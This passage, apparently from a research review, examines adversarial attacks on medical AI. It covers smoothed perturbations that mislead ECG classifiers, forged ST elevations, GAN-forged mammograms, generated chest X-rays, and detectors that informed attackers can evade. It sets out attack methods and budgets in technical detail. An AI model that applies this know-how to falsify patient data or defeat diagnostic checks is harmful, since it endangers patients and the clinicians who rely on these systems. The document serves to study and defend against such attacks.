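A budget of 16/255 is large for a medical image, sixteen times the budget that defeated Ma and colleagues' classifiers. At 4/255, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 0.74 to 0.43. The changes were somewhat visible at 16/255. Three medical interns rated how well the images had kept their quality and gave an average of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still interpretable, and 5 means it is indistinguishable from the original.

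The commercial models in both experiments now have successors. OpenAI's strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's newest generation is Gemini 4. The scores for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may not apply to these newer models, but the same method can be used on them because the attacker needs only a public image encoder and a way to submit the altered scan.

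## Direct attacks on electrocardiogram classifiers

An ECG is harder to alter unnoticed than an X-ray. A change of one grey level disappears into the texture of an image, but a reader can see when an ECG's line turns jagged. Researchers attacking ECG classifiers therefore had to find changes that would mislead the network but that a cardiologist would overlook. They succeeded on digital recordings, but attacks on the live signal have worked much less well. The newest attacks make changes so large that the correct diagnosis may change too.

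### How a heart tracing differs from an image

Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on an electrocardiogram. A small bump, the P wave, appears as the upper chambers activate. A tall spike follows as the lower chambers activate, and its highest point is the R peak. A broader bump, the T wave, comes last. The ST segment is the stretch between the spike and the T wave. Cardiologists judge rhythm largely from the intervals between R peaks, and they identify many other conditions from the shape of the waves. In atrial fibrillation, the intervals are irregular and the P waves are missing. In some heart attacks, the ST segment rises above its usual level.

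Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, use a row of numbers between −1 and 1 to illustrate how ECGs differ from images. They changed a few of the numbers by 0.1 and displayed both versions, once as grey strips and once as curves. The changes are much easier to see in the curves.

PGD is badly suited to curves, because it can move neighbouring voltage samples in opposite directions and so leave square steps in the tracing.

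An ECG also gives an attacker fewer values to change than an image does, but this has offered little protection. A 30-second single-lead recording at 300 samples per second has 9,000 values, while a 224 × 224 pixel colour image has 150,528.

### Smoothing the perturbation during the attack

Han and colleagues posted their experiment in 2019 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. They used 8,528 single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition in detecting atrial fibrillation. Of these recordings, 5,076 were normal, 758 showed atrial fibrillation, 2,415 showed another rhythm and 279 were too noisy to read. The team trained a 13-layer convolutional network on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy on the three rhythm classes was 0.88.

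An obvious way to remove the square steps is to run PGD and smooth the perturbation afterwards. But smoothing averages neighbouring samples, so changes in opposite directions cancel, and much of the attack's effect may go with them. Han and colleagues put the smoothing inside the optimisation instead:

$$x' = x + \frac{G_1 * u + G_2 * u + \dots + G_5 * u}{5}.$$

Here $x$ is the original tracing, $x'$ is the altered one, and $u$ is a raw perturbation with one entry per sample. Each $G$ is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of weights, and $*$ stands for convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The formula averages the results of five kernels, each covering 5 to 19 samples, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds.

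PGD then adjusts $u$ but measures the loss on the smoothed tracing, so it searches for changes that still mislead the network after smoothing. Since the weights in each kernel sum to 1, the smoothed perturbation cannot exceed the limit set for $u$. That limit was 10 units on the voltage scale of the recordings. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives it as 10 microvolts, about a hundredth of the height of a typical R peak.

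The attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test tracings it had classified correctly. For normal, other-rhythm and noisy tracings, any wrong label counted as a success. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues tried to make the network output "normal", because missing the condition can leave a patient at risk of stroke. In one example, the network went from 100% confidence in atrial fibrillation to 100% confidence in a normal rhythm.

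The 74% success rate counts only tracings that the network first classified correctly. Given the original accuracy of 0.88, it implies an accuracy of roughly 23% under attack. Finlayson and colleagues' PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of retinal and chest classifiers to 0%. The smoothness requirement, the tight voltage limit and the specific target for atrial fibrillation may all have made the ECG attack harder, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

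Medical Xpress (2020) mistakenly reported that the network classified 74% of normal tracings as atrial fibrillation. The 74% figure covers all four classes and several kinds of error.

### What the clinicians could see

Han and colleagues showed 250 pairs of tracings, each an original and its smooth adversarial version, to a specialist in internal medicine and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology, and asked whether both tracings in a pair belonged to the same diagnostic class. On average, the clinicians said yes for 246.5 pairs (98.6%).

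This is good evidence that the diagnosis did not change, but the clinicians compared two nearly identical ECG traces instead of diagnosing each one separately, which makes "same" the natural answer.

Han and colleagues also asked the clinicians to tell altered tracings from originals, using 100 pairs for each kind of attack. They were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The electrophysiologist scored 65% on the smooth examples and the other clinician 59%.

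Smoothing therefore hid most of the evidence of tampering, but probably not all of it. The published abstract describes the examples as "invisible to human expert evaluation", and Lior Jankelson, the senior author, made a similar claim in Healio's *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020). Both claims are slightly too strong. However, a doctor in a clinic has no original to compare with, and would probably find the altered tracing harder to spot than these two clinicians did.

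### Are the examples isolated points?

Han and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are isolated combinations of values that stop working when slightly disturbed. They added random noise to one adversarial tracing, smoothed the perturbation again and clipped it to the original limit. They did this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every variant.

The variants formed a band around the original tracing. Splicing the left part of one variant to the right part of another where the two crossed also produced tracings that the network misclassified. Drawing random values from within the band and smoothing them did the same, again 1,000 times out of 1,000. Across the test set, adding noise still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the tracings that Han and colleagues had successfully attacked.

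The attack thus doesn't depend on reproducing the perturbation exactly. Han and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples "are not rare", which is right if it means that each one has many misclassified neighbours. The result is weaker evidence about how many exist around an ordinary tracing. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 units, but smoothing with the kernels reduces this to about 1.5. Random changes this small usually barely move a network's score, so they should leave a confident answer unchanged, whether it is right or wrong. Adding random smooth noise to the original tracings and counting the errors would have tested the broader claim.

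### Measuring smoothness instead of size

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They made only targeted attacks, on a 34-layer network trained on the same PhysioNet recordings, and set no fixed limit on how much each voltage sample could change. Their attack searches for the tracing closest to the original that gets the chosen label, so the result depends on how distance is measured.

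The usual choice is the Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared changes and ignores their order. A thin spike and a gentle swell can have the same Euclidean size, although only the spike looks odd. Chen and colleagues proposed measuring smoothness instead:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}).$$

The smoothness score is the variance of the differences between neighbouring entries of the perturbation $\delta$. They describe a score of zero as a shift of the whole tracing up or down with its shape unchanged. A perturbation that rises at a steady slope also scores zero, however steep it is, so the measure alone does not keep the change small. Their third measure adds a small Euclidean distance term to the smoothness score.

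They considered a fourth measure, Soft-DTW, which compares curves after stretching them in time to line up their shapes. It took about 12 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for the others, and still left suspicious spikes.

In tests on 1,300 recordings, the Euclidean attack succeeded at least 95% of the time for each of the 12 combinations of true and false label. The smoothness attack reached at least 99.7%, and the attack using the combined measure reached 100%. These rates are higher than the 74% Han and colleagues reported, even though these attacks were targeted, which is usually harder. But the two experiments are hard to compare because these attacks had no voltage limit, and an attack that can keep enlarging the perturbation will nearly always succeed eventually.

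The appearance of the tracings is therefore at least as important as the success rate. Chen and colleagues asked 57 people without medical training which of two adversarial tracings looked closer to the original. Participants chose the smoothness version over the Euclidean one in 81% of comparisons.

Three cardiologists then classified 48 shuffled tracings: 12 originals and three adversarial versions of each. All three gave every adversarial tracing the same diagnosis as its original. This test is stricter than judging pairs side by side, but it used only 12 original recordings and covered only confusions between normal and abnormal rhythms.

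The cardiologists apparently noticed some of the perturbations but took them for instrument noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that most of the changes fell in the valleys between peaks, while the cardiologists relied on the peak-to-peak intervals. If so, a change may not need to be invisible as long as it looks like an ordinary fault and leaves those intervals unchanged. Even the Euclidean versions, which had small peaks that Chen and colleagues call almost impossible in a real heart rhythm, did not change any cardiologist's diagnosis.

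### Altering the signal before the device records it

All of these attacks edit a stored recording. Medical Xpress reported that Han and colleagues thought their attack would be difficult to repeat on a real device, because it requires direct access to the data. An attacker could instead add interference to the signal during the measurement, but would not know exactly when the recording begins or what the patient's next heartbeats will look like.

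Chen and colleagues simulated this situation in software. They computed a perturbation on one recording, passed it through filters like those in ECG devices, shifted it by random amounts and added it to 100 other recordings of the same class. The average success rate was between 97% and 100% for every combination of labels, but fell in most cases when the perturbation covered only part of the recording. The cardiologists did not see these tracings, which matters because a perturbation that must work on many patients at any starting time probably has to be larger.

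In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) attacked an ECG classifier using real hardware. Their target network classifies individual heartbeats and was 93.4% accurate on unaltered test beats. They computed two short perturbations, one to make any beat look like a premature beat from the upper chambers and the other to make it look like one from the lower chambers. In simulation, these worked 65.4% and 56.2% of the time, respectively.

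The hardware results were far worse. Ono and colleagues recorded one healthy volunteer's ECG for two minutes at a time and injected the perturbation into the wired signal 40 times. They ran ten trials with each perturbation and ten with none. The upper-chamber perturbation added about five false premature beats per trial, and the lower-chamber one added about three.

Without an attack, the network already produced 11.6 false upper-chamber beats per trial, so the five extra ones might not draw much attention or change what a doctor does. The three lower-chamber beats are more striking because the control recordings had none. The attack mostly failed, even though Ono and colleagues had full access to the network and a wired connection to the measurement. They suggest that hardware noise and errors in matching the perturbation to the length of each heartbeat may be part of the reason.

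Their perturbations were also conspicuous, reaching 19% and 40% of the beat's full height, and Ono and colleagues acknowledge that an ECG specialist could find the signal suspicious. The experiment shows that a physical attack is possible in principle, but gives little reason to think one would work reliably, especially from a distance or without knowledge of the network.

### The case for larger, realistic changes

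Jia and Liao argue that research on tiny perturbations tests the wrong thing, because in a hospital a cardiologist also checks the ECG. The cardiologist, whom they call a "Human Firewall", disregards high-frequency jitter because it looks like a technical fault. They think a serious test should use changes that look like real heart activity and could mislead the doctor as well as the software.

Jia and Liao's method, SCAR, computes a universal perturbation, a single waveform that the attacker adds to every patient's 12-lead recording. They say the 10-microvolt limit is too small for this because heart waveforms vary so much between people. They allow 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead (V1), and 0.2 millivolts in the other chest leads, 10 and 20 times that limit. They also keep the perturbation below 15 hertz and smooth it over about 50 milliseconds.

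Like Han and colleagues' attack, SCAR smooths the perturbation during optimisation. It was compared with an older universal attack that had the same voltage limits but was filtered only after optimisation. Both attacks started from a convolutional network trained on PTB-XL, a large public ECG collection. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Recordings and network | Filtered afterwards | SCAR |
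|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, original network | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| PTB-XL, ResNet | 16.6% | 58.1% |
| PTB-XL, convolutional-transformer hybrid | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| CPSC2018, convolutional network | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, convolutional network | 31.1% | 35.4% |

Smoothing during the attack made a big difference on the ResNet and very little on the other networks. Most transfer rates are below 36%, although Jia and Liao describe the transfer as robust. An attacker without the target network would fail more than half the time on three of the four networks.

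Jia and Liao's criticism of earlier work is partly right. It fits ordinary PGD, which they use to illustrate the "invisible noise" approach, since Han and colleagues' clinicians recognised PGD tracings 95% of the time. It fits the smooth attack less well, because clinicians spotted it only 62% of the time, and *CPR* (2025) describes such perturbations as biologically plausible waveforms that ordinary frequency filters do not remove.

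A doctor who reads a tracing with a tiny perturbation will still reach the right diagnosis, so the perturbation does harm where no one checks the software's answer, for instance on a watch. In the Healio interview, Jankelson recommended that a human expert interpret every ECG recorded for a medical purpose. That would protect well against Han and colleagues' attack but much less well against a convincing forgery.

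### Does the true diagnosis survive?

Of the successful SCAR attacks, 90.2% made the network report a heart attack, although Jia and Liao had not chosen this target. They attribute this to the perturbation raising the ST segment, a classic sign of a heart attack, and call the result a "semantic morphological forgery".

If that is what happens, it is doubtful whether these are adversarial examples. The true diagnosis is in one sense unchanged, because the patient's heart is still healthy, but the classifier receives only the tracing, and a raised ST segment does suggest a heart attack. A perfect reader of ECGs would give the same wrong answer. The attack would then show that someone can falsify medical data, which was already known, but little about a flaw in the network.

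International criteria for diagnosing a heart attack generally require the ST segment to rise by at least 0.1 millivolts in two neighbouring leads, or by 0.2 millivolts in leads V2 and V3 for men aged 40 and over. SCAR's voltage limits allow changes of this size, so the perturbation alone could make a healthy tracing meet the criteria.

Chen and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from substitution, in which someone submits another patient's ECG under the victim's name. Substitution deceives both the software and the doctor, and a more accurate classifier would not prevent it. They suggest comparing the new ECG with the patient's earlier recordings, since ECGs are distinctive enough to identify people. A forged ST segment is closer to substitution than to Han and colleagues' attack, but it leaves much of the patient's own ECG in place, so an identity check might miss it.

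There is some reason to doubt the forgery explanation, though, because SCAR adds the same waveform to every recording, and Jia and Liao describe no step that aligns it with the patient's heartbeats. A bump that falls on the ST segment in one patient could fall on the P wave in another, or drift through the cardiac cycle if the heart rate differs. Their example of a raised ST segment cannot establish that most of the misclassified tracings have one. Where it doesn't appear, the network may have made a genuine mistake.

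*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) perturbs a compressed representation of the ECG and then converts it back into a tracing, on the grounds that changes to the raw signal often look physiologically implausible. This should give more natural waveforms, but an altered ECG can look natural and still correspond to a different diagnosis from the original.

Whether a perturbation preserves the true label probably also depends on the diagnosis. A small, smooth change in wave height barely alters the intervals between R peaks, so an irregular rhythm remains irregular. An attack on a recording of atrial fibrillation is therefore more likely to preserve the label. A heart attack, however, can show up as a change in wave height, so the same kind of perturbation may create or erase the evidence for it.

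Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found changes below 0.2 millivolts consistent with plausible disease, but they do not say how many cardiologists took part or how many tracings they read. A blinded test like Chen and colleagues' would be more informative. If cardiologists who had not seen the originals still called the altered tracings normal, the network would have made a real error, but if they diagnosed heart attacks, its classification would largely match theirs.

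## Whether clinicians or software can spot an altered input

How much protection a clinician offers depends on what the attacker changed. Invisible noise leaves the visible signs of disease unchanged, so a radiologist can miss the tampering and still make the right diagnosis. A forged lesion adds a false sign of disease, so it leads to a wrong diagnosis unless someone notices the forgery. In tests, radiologists have missed many forged images. Some software detectors have reached an AUROC above 0.98, but mostly against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

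### Invisible noise and forged lesions

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that an expert may easily catch an attack with invisible noise, because the software's answer no longer matches what the image shows. Ma and colleagues also expect such perturbations to have little effect on a diagnosis when medical experts are involved. Clinicians who read altered ECGs for Han and Chen and their colleagues nearly always kept the original diagnosis. But the argument assumes that somebody reads the image independently. Neither Zhou's team nor Ma's tested whether a doctor would overrule a confident wrong answer from the software.

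A forged lesion or ST segment can change the correct reading of an image or ECG. If someone paints a convincing tumour into a mammogram, a classifier that reports cancer has read the image correctly. Even an attack that isn't designed to forge anything can change the correct reading, as it did for some of the X-rays that Pal and colleagues altered.

### Five radiologists and the altered mammograms

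Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to separate cancer from healthy or benign cases, using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They then built two image generators with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. One generator inserted cancerous tissue into negative mammograms, and the other removed it from positive ones. Researchers have forged CT scans in a similar way.

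The classifier got 363 of the 438 unaltered test images right. When these 363 images were altered, it changed its answer on 251 (69.1%). Removing cancer changed its answer on 42 of 44 images, and inserting cancer changed it on 209 of 319.

When Zhou and colleagues scored the classifier against the forged diagnoses, its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 for real images and real diagnoses. The classifier therefore separated forged cancers from forged healthy images better than it separated the real ones. The generators may have made cancer more obvious than it is in most patients, or they may have left traces that the classifier treated as signs of cancer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the radiologists judged only whether each image was real and did not diagnose it.

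Five breast-imaging specialists took part. After two practice rounds with real mammograms, each reader saw 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. The readers then trained on 100 sets, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, with no further explanation. After training, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered. The table shows the percentage they judged correctly before and after training.

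| Reader's experience | Altered images | Real images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29 → 30 | 94 → 85 | 61 → 58 |
| 13 years | 51 → 65 | 65 → 49 | 58 → 57 |
| 12 years | 35 → 51 | 100 → 97 | 67 → 75 |
| 7 years | 71 → 70 | 94 → 95 | 82 → 82 |
| Under 1 year | 44 → 27 | 61 → 65 | 53 → 46 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training showed promise, but the evidence for this is weak. Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years recognised more altered images but also rejected more real ones, which suggests that this reader had become more suspicious rather than better at telling them apart. The five readers' average accuracy was 64% both before and after training. However, the training consisted only of looking at examples without guidance, and a proper course might work better.

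Some readers also mistook real images for altered ones. In the second practice round every image was real, but the readers did not know this, and three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% as real. All the images had a lower resolution than the original mammograms, which may have made real ones look odd and may also have hidden traces of forgery.

### Chest X-rays from general-purpose image generators

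Zhou and colleagues had to train their own generators, but commercial models can now produce images from a written request alone. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one image model from OpenAI and one from Google to produce X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, or pneumonia. They gave each model either a text description alone or the same text plus a real, normal X-ray of a person of similar age and the same sex.

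Four radiologists viewed the 1,280 synthetic X-rays mixed with 320 real ones. They recognised 56.1% of the images made from text alone as synthetic, but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. They also mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for synthetic ones. Their agreement about the images that started from a real X-ray was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

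Starting from a real X-ray probably helps because it already has a believable skeleton, contrast and noise pattern. The models still changed much of the image. Average structural similarity to the starting image was 0.68 for OpenAI's model and 0.61 for Google's, well below the 0.91 for Pal and colleagues' attack.

Wang and colleagues then returned to the forgeries made from real X-rays. They showed each radiologist the ones that radiologist had missed, each beside a real X-ray of a patient with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the forgery 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84.4% for Google's. Guessing would give 50%, so the comparison helped, but less than these figures suggest. Clinics also rarely have a suitable comparison image or a reason to make the comparison.

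The radiologists knew which disease each image was supposed to show, and four-fifths of the images were synthetic, a far higher share than any hospital would see. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the added disease was medically correct, so the experiment measures how real the images look but does not test whether they would change a diagnosis.

A study in the journal *Radiology*, led by Tordjman (2026), partly fills this gap with X-rays that were synthetic from the start. Seventeen radiologists first rated the technical quality of a mix of real and ChatGPT-generated images without knowing the study's purpose. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 41% noticed unprompted that some images were artificial. Once they knew, they told real from synthetic images with an average accuracy of 75%, and individual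 scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On a separate set of chest X-rays, half of them made by a specialised generator, average accuracy was 70%.

JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists diagnosed the findings with about 92% accuracy on both real and synthetic images. They read fabricated findings much as they read real ones, so skill in diagnosis gives little protection against a good forgery. Tordjman's team found no link between years of practice and success in spotting synthetic images, and the best of Zhou's five readers had the second-shortest career.

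Chatbots were not reliable detectors. Tordjman reports that GPT-4o, which had generated the images, classified 85% correctly, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%.

### Detectors that use the network's internal features

A more specialised detector uses the classifier's features, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes from an image. Ma and colleagues trained detectors to tell normal images from adversarial ones using the features from their retinal, chest and skin classifiers. They attacked images that the classifiers had labelled correctly, trained the detectors on about four-fifths of the images and tested them on the rest.

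They compared four kinds of input. The simplest was the list of features from the second-last dense layer, close to the network's output. Another was a coarsened version of the same list. A third input, kernel density, measures whether an image has many training images of its class nearby:

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

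Here $z(x)$ is the feature list for image $x$, $X_k$ is the set of training images from the same class, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. A low score means the image is unusual for its class.

The last input, local intrinsic dimensionality, describes how an image's neighbours are spread out:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

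The distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour is $r_i$. For an image with ten neighbours, the formula gives 1.6 if nine of them lie at half the distance of the tenth, and 10.5 if they lie at nine-tenths of that distance. Ma and colleagues computed this value at every layer.

The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling altered images from normal ones. The first number is for the one-step attack and the second for PGD.

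| Detector input | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Kernel density | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Coarsened features | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.95 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.93 |

The detector that used the internal features directly scored above 0.98 in every test, including those with two further attacks. The lowest score, 0.65, came from local intrinsic dimensionality on skin images under the one-step attack. The skin test set had only 107 images, so its figures are imprecise. The one-step attack also failed more often on skin images than on the others, and an altered image that barely changes the classifier's output may be harder to tell from a normal one.

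Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on others, and the AUROC was 1.00 every time. This is weak evidence that the detectors generalise, because the same underlying images were used for training and testing. A detector could have scored well partly by memorising the normal images. On skin images, the detector did slightly better on an unfamiliar attack with familiar images than on a familiar attack with new images, which suggests this may have happened. The attacks were also similar, since three of the four take repeated small gradient steps.

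### Why the altered images stand out

To explain the high detection rates, Ma and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most influenced the classifier's output. In a photograph of a cat, the attack shifted the most influential region from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In the medical examples, the attack shifted it from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They add that a medical image normally activates only a small part of the network's feature map, so a distortion elsewhere stands out.

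This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of example images. A direct test would measure the shift in attention for every image and check whether the detectors do best where the shift is largest. A simpler explanation is that the attacks may be easy to detect because they are designed only to raise the classifier's error, with nothing to keep its internal features within their normal range. In that case, the ease of detection would have more to do with how the attacks work than with anything special about medical images.

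### Attackers who know about the detector

The main objection to these results is that the attacks were not designed to fool the detector. An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both it and the classifier, so tests that omit such attacks overstate the protection. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) reports that later attacks designed to evade such detectors got past them.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, take the objection furthest. They attacked networks that turn raw MRI signals into pictures, causing them to produce images with details that were not in the patient. They declined to train a detector because, they argued, testing one against attacks not designed to evade it would create "a false sense of security". They tried a simpler check, which used three standard measures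 of image quality to compare the network's picture with one from a conventional algorithm. The scores for attacked and normal scans overlapped almost entirely, although the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

Buğday and colleagues write that no satisfying general-purpose method exists, and they expect all trained detectors to fail. Yao and colleagues' results are some evidence against that expectation. Their defence compresses the image to remove fine detail, then examines features from early and late layers. They trained the detector against attacks aimed at the detector itself. It kept an AUROC of at least 0.987 on retinal and chest images when attackers knew its design and weights. Without compression, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93.

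So a detector can do well against an informed attack, at least one carried out by its own designers. The result would be more convincing if outsiders had also tried and failed, because NIST describes earlier defences that stronger attacks later broke. The defence scored lowest, at 0.923, against an ordinary attack that kept the Euclidean size of the change small, whereas its training had limited the change to each pixel.

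### Adding noise and watching the prediction

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a detector that needs no training. It adds weak random noise to an image and compares the classifier's output before and after. The expectation is that noise barely affects the answer for a normal image but disrupts a carefully computed perturbation, so that the answer swings back towards the correct class. The detector raises an alarm if the change exceeds

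$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t),$$

where $t$ stands for the changes that the same noise causes in normal images.

The study covered three networks, four attacks, and three kinds of image: children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the attacked images and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of normal ones. These averages exclude images that the classifier had misclassified before any attack, as well as attacks that failed to change its output. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible, since they do no harm. When the study included all 624 test images for one network on chest X-rays, the detector flagged 86.1%.

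The repeated-step attacks also stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer, so their images probably lay just across the boundary between two diagnoses, where a little noise can push them back. Attacks that leave the classifier fully confident in its wrong answer, as Finlayson and colleagues' did, are much harder to detect. Most of Han and colleagues' adversarial ECGs still fooled the classifier after noise was added, though that noise was small and smooth.

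The study does not test an attacker who knows about the detector, so the 94.8% result applies only to unaware attackers. It argues that a noise-resistant attack would be difficult to create, and its conclusion mentions the "inability to craft an adaptive attack", but it includes no experiments on crafting one.

False alarms would be a burden. At a false-alarm rate of about 3%, a hospital that checked 1,000 unaltered scans a day would get about 30 alarms. Staff could not settle many of them by looking for signs of tampering, because the perturbations are nearly invisible. The sensible response would be to set the classifier's answer aside and have a radiologist read the scan.

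## Experiments on what makes medical models easy to attack

Ma and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues both argue that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs. One experiment that compared the two on nearly equal terms supports a modest version of this claim. Only some of the proposed reasons are backed by experiments. The one with the strongest evidence is that most developers build medical models from the same few public networks, which made attacks transfer far better between models in experiments on retinal photographs and chest X-rays.

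### Ma and colleagues' explanation

The claim that medical classifiers are easier to attack than photograph classifiers rests on a comparison of perturbation budgets. Ma and colleagues fooled their medical classifiers using PGD with a budget of 1/255 or less, and they put the budget for everyday photographs above 8/255. The second figure comes from another team's targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. Goodfellow and colleagues made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by changing pixels by only one grey level (1/255). One photograph can't show how often such a small change is enough, but it does show that attacks on photographs don't always need a budget of 8/255.

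Ma and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is texture. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect the loss most, and found larger sensitive regions in some medical images than in photographs. They suggest that richly textured tissue makes the network respond to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more areas to exploit. They call this only a partial answer, since many photographs are richly textured too. They also barely tested it, as they showed maps for a handful of images and did not measure texture.

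They put more weight on network size. Researchers designed ResNet-50 to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and Ma and colleagues think it is too large for a simple medical task. To support this, they mapped the loss around individual images:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon_1 g + \varepsilon_2 g^{\perp}.$$

Here $g$ is the sign of the classifier's input gradient, $g^{\perp}$ is the sign of a surrogate model's input gradient, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ run from 0 to 8/255. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

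But a steep loss is nearly the same as vulnerability, because PGD succeeds when a small change to the input raises the loss a lot. The maps therefore show the difference but don't explain it. Ma and colleagues would have had to vary network size to show that it is the cause, but all their medical classifiers were ResNet-50s.

### A comparison on nearly equal terms

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) trained the same six networks on seven radiology collections and four collections of ordinary images. The medical tasks ranged from finding bleeding on brain CT scans to finding arthritis in knee X-rays. All tasks had two classes, and each training set had 500 to 1,750 images of 224 × 224 pixels. They ran the one-step attack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured how much the average loss rose.

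The loss typically rose more for the medical models. This is better evidence than Ma and colleagues' comparison, because the attack and the number of classes were the same for both groups of models. However, three of the four ordinary collections consist of tiny pictures, about 30 pixels across, which Konz and Mazurowski had to enlarge. The enlarged pictures lack fine detail, so networks trained on them may react differently to pixel-level changes. The medical models also tended to perform worse before the attack, and less confident predictions are easier to change.

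Konz and Mazurowski propose that medical models are more fragile because medical images with different labels can look very alike. They call this property label sharpness and estimate it from 1,000 images:

$$\hat K = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\|x_j - x_k\|}.$$

The labels $y$ are 0 or 1, so pairs with the same label contribute nothing, and $\hat K$ is 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. $\hat K$ was about 2.5 times as high for medical collections as for ordinary ones. This makes sense, because a small tumour changes the diagnosis but very little of the scan. A classifier that correctly labels scans with and without the tumour has to change its answer over a short distance.

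Konz and Mazurowski also derive a lower bound on the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\hat K$. But the actual distance doesn't have to shrink when the lower bound does. The derivation also relies on how fast labels change between real images, and they note that their smoothness assumptions don't cover adversarially altered images.

The measurements fit the idea only loosely. Across the six networks and four budgets, the correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss ranged from 0.18 to 0.77. With only eleven collections, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily arise by chance, and 16 of the 24 correlations were no higher than that. Any other property that separates medical from ordinary images would also produce a correlation. Label sharpness is a plausible contributor, but this experiment can't separate its effect from the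 effects of those other properties.

### Do smaller networks resist attack better?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared a plain five-layer network with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on the same three medical tasks. They trained each network ten times per task from random starting weights. The tasks were detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, detecting melanoma on skin photographs, and sorting optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section, into four categories. The table gives accuracy before and after PGD.

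| Network | Chest X-ray | Skin | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers | 96.4% → 88.4% | 96.4% → 92.6% | 96.3% → 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% → 15.1% | 95.5% → 53.3% | 95.5% → 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% → 7.1% | 95.0% → 38.2% | 95.0% → 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4% → 0.4% | 95.1% → 41.8% | 95.1% → 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% → 0.8% | 95.2% → 43.6% | 95.2% → 36.1% |

The study gives no units for its budgets, but they were probably 1/255 for chest X-rays, 0.1/255 for skin and 2/255 for OCT. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budget at which the most and least robust networks differed most, so the table shows the effect at its largest. Each ResNet also has exactly the same accuracy on unaltered skin images as on unaltered OCT images, which looks like a copying error. Even so, the five-layer network's 88.4% on chest X-rays is very high for a model trained without any defence.

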